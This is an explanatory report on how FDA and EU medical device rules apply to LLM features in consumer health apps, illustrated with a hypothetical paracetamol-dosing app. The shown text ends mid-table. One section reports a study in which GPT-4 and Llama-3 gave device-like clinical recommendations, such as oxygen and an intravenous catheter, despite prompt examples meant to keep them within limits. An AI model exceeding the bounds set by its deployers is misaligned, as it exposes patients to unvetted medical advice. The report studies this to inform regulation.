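# How medical device software regulation handles LLM features in consumer health apps

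## What makes a health app feature a medical device, and why are LLMs hard to fit into the rules?

Medical device regulation governs the sale of products for diagnosing, preventing and treating disease. It covers syringes, pacemakers, scanners and software, including software that runs on an ordinary phone. A program that serves a medical purpose without being part of medical hardware is *software as a medical device* (SaMD), a definition repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the device rules. The European Union's governing law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), or the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

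Some consumer health apps now contain a large language model (LLM) that answers questions about symptoms, coaches people on sleep or diet, or collects information used in treatment decisions. An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so the same question can get different answers. Device rules were developed for software whose maker could specify in advance what it would do and then test that it did. LLM features don't fit that pattern well, and the first difficulty is deciding whether a feature is a device.

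### Intended use

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU's list of medical purposes is similar and adds monitoring, prediction and prognosis.

So one app can be a medical device while another that uses the same sensor, and even much of the same code, is not. An app that offers tips for falling asleep, or charts how long its user slept, has a wellness purpose. But an app that uses the same night's data to tell the user that they have sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, has a diagnostic purpose. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) counts claims to help manage stress or support weight-loss goals as wellness claims, but not claims to help treat an anxiety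 disorder or to treat obesity. In Europe, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) excludes fitness apps from the rules but includes a smartwatch app that alerts the wearer to irregular heartbeats in order to detect arrhythmia.

A product's maker mostly decides what it is for, though in the US the maker's word is not final. *Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bases intended use on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show that intent, so a line at the bottom of the screen reading "not medical advice" is one piece of evidence among several. The EU's equivalent term, *intended purpose*, depends more on the maker's own words in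 the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

Danger does not come into the EU's test. The Medical Device Coordination Group is explicit that the risk of harm is no criterion for whether software is a device. A word processor in which a doctor mistypes a dose can kill someone and is not a device; an app that diagnoses athlete's foot is one. Risk matters afterwards, when it helps to settle how strictly the rules apply. (In the US it also matters to some exemptions, such as the one for low-risk general wellness products.)

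Regulators usually examine an app's functions separately. The FDA's online tool for developers opens with *Step 1*, where they list every software function in the product and repeat the assessment for each. A single app can therefore contain a sleep diary that is not a device and an apnoea detector that is.

LLMs are hard to fit into these rules because their output can go beyond the purpose their maker intended. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing paper for its advisers, gives the example of a conventional app that lets people enter a herb and a drug and reports any interactions described in the literature. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone. If a developer rebuilt the app with a generative model for the same use, but without enough control, it might direct a patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which would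 be a new, more medical function that nobody planned. It might also invent an interaction. In that case, the FDA notes, the product may still not be a device, even though it gives false information about medicines. Intended use is a good test for a product that does what it was built to do, but it works much less well when the maker cannot fully describe the product's range of behaviour.

The underlying model usually falls outside the definition of a medical device. Most app developers build on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model supplied by another company that generally does not intend it for any medical use. The European Union similarly excludes general-purpose software, even in a healthcare setting. But once a developer builds that model into a product with a medical purpose, the product can be a device, and the developer is responsible for it.

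### Laws, guidance and standards

Three kinds of text govern a device maker's work, and they differ in how binding they are. Laws are binding. In the US, these are the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the federal regulations under it. In the EU, the law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

Official guidance explains how an authority reads the law, but it is not legally binding. The FDA notes that "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of all EU member states, also says its guidance has no legal force, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Discussion papers rank below guidance. They include the FDA's 2024 briefing paper and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency released in August 2026 with a request for comments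 by October 19. These papers are good evidence of the FDA's concerns, but they don't reliably indicate what it will require.

Technical standards come from private bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two most important for health software are ISO 14971, which covers risk management, and IEC 62304, which covers the processes for developing and maintaining software over its life. Both are voluntary. In the EU, however, some standards are *harmonised standards*, which a maker can follow to demonstrate conformity with the legal requirements they cover. The European Commission keeps the list and revised it in June 2026, as NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026) reports. Although IEC 62304 is voluntary, Fimea, the Finnish regulator, points makers to it after saying that it expects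 them to develop software according to the state of the art, including life-cycle and risk management. A maker may take another approach but has to show that it is as good.

In the US, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices itself before sale and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones. In the EU, a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a member state, must assess all but the lowest-risk devices before they can carry the CE mark needed for sale. National authorities then police the market. They also rule on borderline products case by case, though the Commission can decide for the whole Union.

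### An example: the fever app

In a hypothetical app, the parent of a feverish child types "she's boiling, two and a bit, was about 12 kilos at her last check". An LLM extracts the child's age and weight, and the app then shows a dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The dose might come from the LLM or from a fixed formula. In the second design, the formula is part of a *deterministic wrapper*, which is fixed code around an LLM that limits its inputs, its outputs or the decisions it can influence.

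### Verification, validation and risk

Device makers have to both verify and validate their software. *Verification* checks that the software meets its specification. If the fever app's specification requires the extracted weight to match the weight in the parent's message, a tester can feed in a few thousand messages and count the mismatches. *Validation* checks that the product meets its users' needs in its intended use. For the fever app, this means checking that real parents, tired and in a hurry, end up giving the right amount of medicine.

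A product can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose the app correctly reports a dose of 180 milligrams for the 12-kilogram child. Children's paracetamol syrup comes in more than one strength. In the weaker British version, with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, that dose is 7.5 millilitres. A parent who pours 7.5 millilitres of the stronger version, with 250 milligrams in every 5, gives 375 milligrams, about twice what the app advised. The software met its specification, but the specification was at fault because it covered only the dose in milligrams and not the volume of syrup to give.

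How much any such failure matters depends on its risk, which ISO 14971 defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The maker identifies what could go wrong, estimates how probable and severe each harm is, reduces the risks that are too high and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A clumsy sentence in one reply out of five might need no action, but a tenfold overdose of paracetamol suggested in one conversation out of 100,000 might well need it, because too much paracetamol can destroy the liver.

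The probability half of this is fairly easy to estimate for conventional software. A bug in fixed code appears every time the triggering conditions arise, so the maker needs to estimate how often they arise. With an LLM, the maker must also estimate the chance that the model mishandles a message it handled properly the last time, so a single successful test proves little. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who runs 300 independent conversations has about a 74% chance of seeing no mistake (0.999³⁰⁰).

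### Why LLM output is hard to pin down

The variation begins with the way an LLM writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one. Say the text so far is "You can repeat the dose every", and the model gives "four" a probability of 55%, "six" 40% and "eight" 5% (invented figures). If the software picks at random in those proportions, about two in five parents will read "six". The model then uses the chosen word to compute the next probabilities, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can use a setting called temperature to control how often the software picks unlikely candidates. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. That removes most of the variation, though small differences in how busy servers group and round their calculations can still cause some.

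Turning down the randomness doesn't remove variation caused by wording. The FDA points out that a slight change in the phrasing of a request can change the response. For example, "two and a bit" and "27 months" can describe the same child's age but are different inputs to the model.

A tester also cannot try every input. If the fever app used a form instead of a chat, with ages from 3 to 143 months and weights from 5 to 50 kilograms in steps of 100 grams, there would be about 64,000 possible entries, and a computer could check the dose for every one in moments. In a chat, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible 20-word messages. Most are gibberish, but if just one in a trillion trillion were something a parent might type, 10^36 would remain. The FDA has therefore judged it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". It went further in its August 2026 paper, writing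 that evaluation methods built for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs "may not be appropriate" for generative devices, according to DHInsights, a digital health publication.

A developer who uses a supplier's foundation model over the internet may find that the supplier has retrained or replaced it, so that earlier test results describe a model no longer in use. The developer may also know little about how the supplier trained the model, or on what data. Device makers have faced a milder form of this problem for years with ordinary off-the-shelf software. The FDA, quoting its older guidance, says the maker gives up control of the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. The problem is sharper for LLMs because a change meant to improve the model at one task can shift its behaviour at others. Device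 law is poorly suited to such changes because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA's scheme relies on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same.

### Deterministic, predictable and correct

Arguments about LLMs in medicine often confuse three properties. Software is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is *predictable* if someone can tell from its design or earlier tests how it will behave on an untested input. It is *correct* if its output is right.

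Deterministic software can be consistently wrong. If the fever app's formula expects kilograms and the app feeds it pounds, a 12-kilogram child will get more than double the proper dose every time. Such an error is at least easy to reproduce, and it won't recur once a programmer has corrected it.

Determinism does not guarantee predictability either. An LLM with its randomness fully switched off always gives the same reply to the same message. But a parent who adds a comma or misspells "kilos" has sent a different message, and nobody can work out the reply without running the model. Repeating the old tests will produce identical results, but those results don't show how the model will reply to the new message.

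An LLM that phrases its advice differently every time may still be correct, and predictable in the respects that matter. If it always tells parents of a feverish two-month-old to seek medical help at once, the variation in wording is harmless.

The glossary of the FDA's 2024 paper combines two properties in its definition of a *locked model*, which gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. An LLM can have the second property without the first, because its supplier can freeze every internal number while the software still draws words at random. Freezing the model protects a developer against unannounced updates, but it does not make the answers repeatable, and repeatable answers can still be wrong.

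## Which LLM features in consumer apps does the FDA leave unregulated?

An LLM feature can stay outside FDA device regulation in three ways. It may have no medical purpose and so not meet the definition of a device. It may belong to a category of software that Congress has excluded from that definition. Or it may meet the definition, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device requirements, a policy known as *enforcement discretion*. Enforcement discretion gives developers less security than an exclusion, because the FDA can change its policy by reissuing a document, whereas removing an exclusion usually takes an act of Congress.

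The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from FDA device regulation. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) lists five kinds: software for running healthcare facilities, encouraging healthy lifestyles, keeping patient records, transferring or displaying device data, and providing some types of clinical decision support. The exclusions for healthy lifestyles and decision support matter most for consumer LLM features, and the FDA reissued its guidance on both on 6 January 2026. It withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD) the same day, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

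*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA did not seek public comment before revising its wellness and decision support guidance, which is unusual for changes of this size. It also quotes the agency's commissioner, who said in a video that the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence. However, the wellness guidance never mentions AI, and the decision support guidance mentions it only once, in a list of methods that a developer might disclose.

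### The general wellness test

The Act excludes software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's wellness policy also covers physical products and some claims that mention a disease. A product qualifies if it is intended only for general wellness and poses a low risk to its users and other people.

Many wellness claims, such as tracking sleep or improving endurance, don't mention disease. A maker can also name a chronic disease if the link between lifestyle and the disease is generally accepted and the maker says only that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For example, an app can record sleep, work and exercise on the grounds that a healthy routine may help people live well with anxiety. FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining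 or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, a step in the agency's online tool for developers, notes that products with these disease-related claims may still be devices. If they are, they depend on the FDA's discretion not to enforce device requirements.

The risk test is mostly about physical danger, and bad information hardly counts. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place. In a worked example about software that records workouts, the FDA acknowledges that the measurements may be inaccurate but still treats the product as low risk because its maker makes no claims about disease. This is reasonable for a step counter but less so for an LLM, whose main danger is wrong advice. The FDA could argue that an LLM is itself a technology that needs specific controls, but it doesn't do so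 in any of its examples. It does warn that being covered by the policy is not evidence that a product is safe or effective.

### Wearables that estimate blood pressure or glucose

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of how the feature is marketed.

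Six months later the agency largely gave up that position. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that enforcement discretion now expressly includes wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The sensing must be non-invasive, the output must serve only wellness, and the product must not substitute for an FDA-authorised device or prompt any specific clinical action. Numbers that look like clinical readings need validation, which can come from the manufacturer's own testing. A wristband that shows blood pressure next to sleep and pulse qualifies if its maker has validated the values. A glucose sensor with microneedles does not qualify because the needles pierce the skin, even if its maker warns people with diabetes not to use it.

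LLM developers should pay more attention to the list of things that disqualify a product. The list applies to the user interface and functionality as well as to labels and advertising. It includes:

- references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts that recommend specific clinical action
- guidance on treatment
- claims of clinical accuracy
- intended-use statements about diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

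The ban on naming diseases presumably applies only to products that report body measurements, since it would otherwise contradict the permission to talk about living well with diabetes. An app may still suggest that a professional's evaluation could be helpful, as long as the message doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

A programmer can write a fixed message about a reading, but an LLM that comments on readings writes a new one each time. If a user asks what a blood pressure of 150 over 95 means, a sensible reply would be that it is above the usual cut-off for hypertension and that a doctor might suggest medication. That reply names a disease, applies a diagnostic threshold and comes close to treatment guidance. The product's regulatory status may depend on it, even though nobody at the company wrote it.

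### Decision support for clinicians, but not for patients

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease. The Act excludes it from the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. (The current version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction to the one issued on 6 January.)

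1. **No images, signals or patterns.** The software must not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or streams of sensor data. It can use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. **Medical information.** It works from the kind of information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, and from sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
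3. **Recommendations to a health care professional.** It may offer a professional a ranked list of treatments but may not replace or direct the professional's judgement. A single, specific instruction normally fails. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has not enforced the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.
4. **A basis that the professional can review.** The professional must be able to check the reasons for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Software for urgent decisions fails, because there is too little time to check and because people in a hurry are more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion.

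An LLM for doctors might meet the first three criteria. The fourth is harder to meet because a citation can show a doctor that a source supports the answer without showing how the model arrived at it.

Consumer apps can't use this exclusion. The Act refers to "a health care professional", which the FDA takes to mean someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide care. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The exclusion depends on a trained reader who can recognise a bad recommendation, and most patients can't do that reliably. A program that lets a nurse enter several drugs and see their known interactions can therefore fall outside the definition of a device, but the same program for patients is a device. The FDA gives the example of patient software that calculates insulin doses from meals, glucose readings and planned exercise.

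The dispute over this guidance has mostly been about software for clinicians. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The 2026 revision relaxed the policy for clinicians' software but did not change it for patients' software.

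The FDA publishes a list of software functions that may be medical devices but that it chooses not to regulate because they pose a lower risk. The list includes apps that take users through a checklist of common symptoms, then suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. People ask chatbots for similar advice, but a checklist, unlike a chatbot, can return only the conditions its developers put into it. The FDA also wrote the list before consumer chatbots became common.

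### Dexcom, wearable coaches and ChatGPT Health

Dexcom's Stelo is an over-the-counter glucose sensor for adults who don't use insulin. The FDA cleared it as a device in 2024, and that December Dexcom added a generative AI feature that writes a weekly summary of how the user's glucose relates to meals, sleep and activity, and gives tips. Dexcom presented it as a wellness feature and said that it needed no FDA submission. But Stelo's users include people with type 2 diabetes, for whom deciding what to eat is part of managing a disease.

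The new wellness guidance doesn't help Dexcom much because its glucose provision covers only non-invasive sensing, and Stelo's sensor goes under the skin. Dexcom could better argue that, because the FDA assesses each function separately, the sensor is a device but the summary is lifestyle software under the Act itself, which doesn't require such software to be low-risk. That argument works only if the summary doesn't refer to disease. For example, Dexcom could tell users that their glucose peaked lower on days they walked after dinner, but not that their diet is failing to control their diabetes.

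WHOOP, Oura and Google's Fitbit all offer LLM coaches that answer questions about the wearer's own data. The makers describe them as fitness and wellness guides and say they do not diagnose. Many questions fit that description, such as whether to train after a bad night's sleep. But users can just as easily ask why their resting heart rate has been ten beats per minute higher all week, or whether a new blood pressure pill could explain it. A coach that answers with a likely diagnosis is no longer a general wellness product, regardless of its maker's terms of use.

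OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA reissued its guidance. Medical Economics, a trade publication for doctors, reports that users can connect their health records, Apple Health data and wellness apps, then ask about their own laboratory results and visit summaries. OpenAI describes the product's purpose as "support, not diagnosis" and says it is not for clinical decision-making. Medical Economics points out that this distinction becomes less clear when a patient uses the product at 11 p.m. to decide whether to drive to an emergency room.

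The January guidance did not directly address consumer health chatbots, according to a DHInsights report on a Mount Sinai safety test of ChatGPT Health. That omission is not a ruling that ChatGPT Health falls outside the definition of a device. Interpreting someone's laboratory results is hard to describe as encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and the decision support exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. OpenAI can therefore rely only on the product's stated purpose and the FDA's choice not to enforce its rules. The stated purpose is weaker evidence that the product isn't a device than it would be for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to read medical records.

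### Do general models stay within the limits when told to?

Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. They wrote scenarios in which a clinician gives a model information about a patient, asks for advice and then asks again as the case develops. Their prompts included one or several examples of answers that would keep the software outside the device definition. They judged the models' answers by criteria drawn from the FDA's decision support guidance. They ran every combination of inputs five times and measured the proportion of the five answers that met the criteria.

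The examples didn't stop the models from giving device-like decision support. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models did so across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter.

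The study is good evidence that a few examples in a prompt are a weak control, but much weaker evidence about today's products. Both models are several generations old, the simulated user was a clinician, and the study did not include a deterministic wrapper that could block an answer. The FDA's criteria have also changed since. A single recommendation to a clinician in a non-urgent case might now qualify for enforcement discretion, though advice in an emergency would still fail the fourth criterion.

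### Should purpose or output decide?

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, and four co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that LLM chatbots need approval as medical devices. DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) gives their own summary, which is that LLMs become devices once they enter medical decision-making and regulators must treat them as such. They argue that people look up their symptoms before they see a doctor and may trust a chatbot that talks like a person more than a page of search results, and that the chatbot can state dangerous falsehoods convincingly. TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023) reports their conclusion that almost every medical use of an LLM requires regulatory control in the US and EU, and that LLMs do not qualify for the American decision support exclusion because they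 lack explainability.

Their judgement of the models' quality dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The legal argument holds regardless, because a device that gives excellent medical advice is still a device. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025), which Gilbert co-wrote, extends the reasoning to chatbots that behave like therapists.

The British regulator, the MHRA, puts more weight on what the developer intends. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but is likely to be one if a developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes.

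There is a good case for using a chatbot's intended purpose, rather than its output, to decide whether it is a medical device. If one useful answer about a rash made a chatbot a device, every general chatbot would be one. Device testing also begins with a specified use, so a maker would have nothing definite to test against if its product's legal purpose could be anything the model might say. Some device-like output is clearly desirable. Weissman observed that many of the models' emergency suggestions, such as performing CPR or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, matched what bystanders should do anyway. A test based only on output would treat a chatbot as a device even for giving this standard first-aid advice.

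The trouble with stated purpose is that the maker writes it. Two apps could give the same answers to the same people, and only the one whose maker honestly described it as medical would face review. (That also makes wellness wording attractive as a business strategy.)

US law may not force a choice between the two. Gilbert and his co-authors themselves urge developers to state a specific intended purpose and to constrain prompts and responses so that the product stays within it. The federal rule on intended use already lets the FDA look past the maker's description. The rule does protect the maker of an authorised device from being held to a new use merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way, but this protection doesn't mention consumers, and it wouldn't obviously cover a company that builds a tool for interpreting laboratory results and then disclaims interpretation.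 The FDA could probably treat regular, foreseeable output as evidence of intent without new legislation. So far it has asked questions instead. In July 2026 it requested comments on how the software functions excluded by the Cures Act affect patient safety, including the risk of over-reliance, and in August it released a discussion paper on generative devices.

### The fever app on either side of the line

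The fever app can change status without much change to its code.

| Version | What it does | Likely US status |
|---|---|---|
| Fever library | Shows every parent the same articles about fever | Not a device |
| Symptom checklist | Asks about common signs and advises when to call a doctor | Possibly a device, but one the FDA leaves alone |
| Dose for this child | Tells the parent how much paracetamol to give | Device |
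| Dose screen for nurses | Shows a nurse the same dose, with the formula and its source | Possibly outside the rules as decision support |

The library resembles first-aid encyclopaedias and other reference material that the FDA gives as examples of software that is not a device. Whether the nurses' version goes unregulated depends on the FDA's new leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation, and on the nurse having time to check the calculation.

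There is a grey area between general reference information and a dose recommendation for a specific child. The American label for children's paracetamol lists 160 milligrams for a child of 24 to 35 pounds, which includes a child of 12 kilograms. An app that shows every parent the whole table is a reference work. If it highlights one row based on the weight a parent enters, it is closer to making a recommendation. If it uses its own formula to calculate a dose of 180 milligrams, it is recommending a dose for that child.

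Calling the app a "family wellness companion" wouldn't bring its dosing feature under the FDA's wellness policy. Fever is not a lifestyle matter, and the FDA gives medication dosing as an example of a treatment decision that the policy doesn't cover. The feature is a device whether the LLM or a fixed formula produces the dose, though a deterministic wrapper may make it safer or easier to test.

A wrapper can matter for features the FDA leaves unregulated, though. Suppose the developer adds an LLM to the fever library so that parents can ask questions about the articles. A parent types that the child weighs about 12 kilos and asks how much syrup to give, and the model replies "7.5 millilitres". The developer hasn't changed the app's claims, but the app has given a dose for a particular child. To keep the app a library, the developer could add fixed code that detects questions about doses and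 responds with the label's table and advice to ask a pharmacist.

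## What must a developer show the FDA when an LLM feature is a device?

The fever app's dosing feature is a device, so its developer will normally need the FDA's permission to sell it, through one of three routes. A *510(k) clearance* is for low- and moderate-risk products and requires the developer to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the *predicate*. *De Novo* is for products of similar risk that have no predicate. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, the most demanding route.

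### 510(k) or De Novo

Most AI devices have taken the first route, so using AI doesn't rule out a predicate. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the number of AI-enabled devices on the market at about 1,450. Most had 510(k) clearance, and most were in radiology, cardiology or neurology.

Using a generative model might prevent a device from being substantially equivalent to its predicate. To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA considered a generative device with the same intended use as a conventional predicate and thought it "likely" that the technology could raise such questions. This was a prediction, not a ruling, but a developer would be unwise to ignore it when choosing a route.

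The need for a predicate favours products that resemble older software, whether or not they are safer. Suppose the FDA has cleared an app in which parents enter a child's age and weight on a form and a formula calculates the dose. A competing app uses an LLM to extract the same two numbers from a chat, shows them to the parent for confirmation and passes them to the same formula. Its developer can argue that only the method of entry has changed. If the LLM writes the dose itself, the reviewer has to ask three questions that didn't arise with the old app: how often the LLM gets the dose wrong, whether rewording the message changes the answer, and what happens when the supplier updates the model.

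De Novo doesn't require a comparison with an existing device, but the developer has to produce evidence for a type of product the FDA hasn't classified before. If the FDA grants the request, it can impose *special controls*, which are requirements for that type of device. For a generative device, the agency has suggested that these might include monitoring after sale or a duty to notify the FDA when the device isn't performing as intended. Later products can use the first one as a predicate, so the first developer has to work out much of what counts as adequate evidence.

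Some features will need De Novo or premarket approval because their use is new, regardless of the technology. The FDA's examples of such uses include diagnosis across broad areas of medicine and care delivered directly to patients with little or no professional oversight. People want much of this from a health chatbot. In March 2026, the agency gave *breakthrough designation* to a patient-facing generative product from RecovryAI, which offers the developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

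### The software file

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software documents that should accompany a submission by any of these routes. A developer can propose an alternative to these recommendations, but the quality-system regulation behind them is binding. Since 2 February 2026, that regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management.

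A product needs the more extensive *Enhanced* documentation if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise it needs only *Basic* documentation. The FDA puts a pacemaker in the Enhanced group and an over-the-counter app that notifies users of irregular heart rhythms in the Basic group. The fever app would probably need Enhanced documentation because of the danger of an overdose. Adding a deterministic wrapper wouldn't change that, since the developer has to judge the risk before taking safeguards into account.

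The central document is the *software requirements specification*, which states what the software must do. It normally includes "all ranges, limits, defaults, and specific values that the software will accept". These are easy to state for a form that takes weights from 5 to 50 kilograms, but harder for a chat box, which accepts anything a parent can type. The developer of the fever app could instead specify the values that the formula will accept from the LLM. The FDA also accepts less formal requirements, such as descriptions of how people will use the product.

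An architecture diagram shows how data moves between the parts of the system. For the fever app, it would show what the LLM receives and whether its output is checked before it reaches the parent. Enhanced documentation adds a design specification, which should be detailed enough that programmers have few design decisions left to make. For a generative device, the FDA suggested in 2024 that design details might include the temperature setting, the built-in prompts and how much freedom users have to write their own prompts.

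The hazard analysis follows ISO 14971. Because the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, the FDA advises developers in some cases to set it to 1. The developer of the fever app would then have to assume that the LLM will misread a child's weight, and show what prevents the mistake from hurting anyone.

The FDA ranks the ways to control a hazard. Designing it out comes first, followed by protective measures such as automatic checks, and then warnings. Suppose the LLM reads "27 months, 12 kilos" as a weight of 27 kilograms. A fixed rule could reject that weight as implausible for a two-year-old, and this would rank above a warning telling parents to double-check the dose.

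The developer must also be able to trace each hazard to a requirement, a design feature and a test. For example, the risk of an overdose from a misread weight might lead to the requirement "reject any weight outside the expected range for the child's age", then to the code that enforces it and to tests with weights just inside and just outside the range. A requirement that the LLM should understand what parents mean is harder to trace, because the developer has to choose a set of test messages, decide what counts as understanding them and set a pass mark.

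Test reports give the expected result, the observed result and whether the test passed. After a change, the developer may also need *regression testing*, which means repeating tests the software has already passed to see whether the change broke anything. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a new failure is a clear warning. But suppose an LLM misreads the weight in 1% of messages, at random. It will fail about ten tests in 1,000, and a second run of the unchanged model could easily produce seven failures or 14, on different messages. A developer who changes the prompt therefore can't learn much from one new failure and has to compare failure rates over many runs.

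The file ends with a list of the software's known defects. For each one, the developer describes the problem, its cause if known, its effect on safety and the reason for not fixing it. The list could include an LLM occasionally taking "two and a bit" to mean two months, but the lack of a known fix would not be a good enough reason for leaving the defect in place.

A developer can replace the paperwork on planning, maintenance and version control with a declaration of conformity to the relevant parts of IEC 62304.

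### When the LLM belongs to another company

The FDA has had rules for bought-in software since 1999. The current version, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), covers any generally available component whose life cycle the device maker can't fully control. Its examples are operating systems and printer libraries, but an LLM accessed through a supplier's interface also fits the definition. The FDA's 2024 briefing paper likewise compared such LLMs to off-the-shelf software.

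The developer should identify the component by version, release date and patch number, explain why it suits the device, describe its limitations and list its known defects. The developer should test the device with that exact version or, if the device can run with several versions, validate each one. Ideally, the device checks at start-up that it has the right software and shuts down safely if it doesn't.

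A developer can follow this advice only if the supplier offers a fixed version of its LLM. Many software interfaces let customers request "the latest" model, but a developer that did so would end up selling a device with a component it had never tested. A fixed version is only a temporary solution, because suppliers retire old models. The FDA warns that an off-the-shelf component available today "may not exist two years from now" and expects the developer to plan for that.

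Under Enhanced documentation, the developer should also show that the supplier's development methods are good enough for the intended medical use, perhaps by reviewing the supplier's records, and that support will continue if the supplier changes or abandons the product. For a foundation model, the FDA has said it may also want information about the architecture, training methods and training data. It acknowledges that this "may not be trivial" to obtain, and a small app company has little power to demand it.

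A supplier can send confidential information directly to the FDA in a *device master file*, which the agency can consult without showing it to the app's developer. This works only if the supplier wants medical customers enough to prepare the file.

The FDA says a component may not be appropriate for the device if the remaining risk is unacceptable and the developer also can't vouch for the supplier's methods. So a developer who knows little about how the supplier trained the LLM might still justify using it by making sure its mistakes do little harm. The FDA also asks whether a device's safety functions are isolated from a new off-the-shelf component. In the fever app, they would be isolated if the weight check and the dose formula ran in separate code that the LLM could not alter.

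### Getting permission for future changes

A change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k). This would be a heavy burden for a product whose underlying LLM may need replacing every year or so. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applied the idea to AI devices. Its current version dates from August 2025.

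A PCCP has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the *modification protocol*, explains how the developer will make and test each change and what results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then release a planned change without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the change achieves the required results.

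For example, the fever app's developer might plan to move to a newer version of its LLM. The protocol could require testing the new version on 3,000 new messages and permit release only if it misread none of the weights. If the messages represent what parents type, zero errors would give 95% confidence that the error rate was below about one in 1,000. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data. Since the developer probably doesn't know what the supplier trained the LLM on, the safest course is to write fresh messages and keep them off the internet.

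Changes must remain within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive reports, and they must be specific and verifiable, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. It takes some guesswork to apply those rules to LLMs. The worked scenarios in the 2024 version concern products such as skin lesion software, ventilator settings and X-rays of feeding tubes. For the fever app, the likely answers are:

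| Change | Could a PCCP cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt so that the LLM handles pounds better | Probably, because the task and the tests stay the same |
| Moving to a newer version from the same supplier | Probably, if the developer can test it before users get it |
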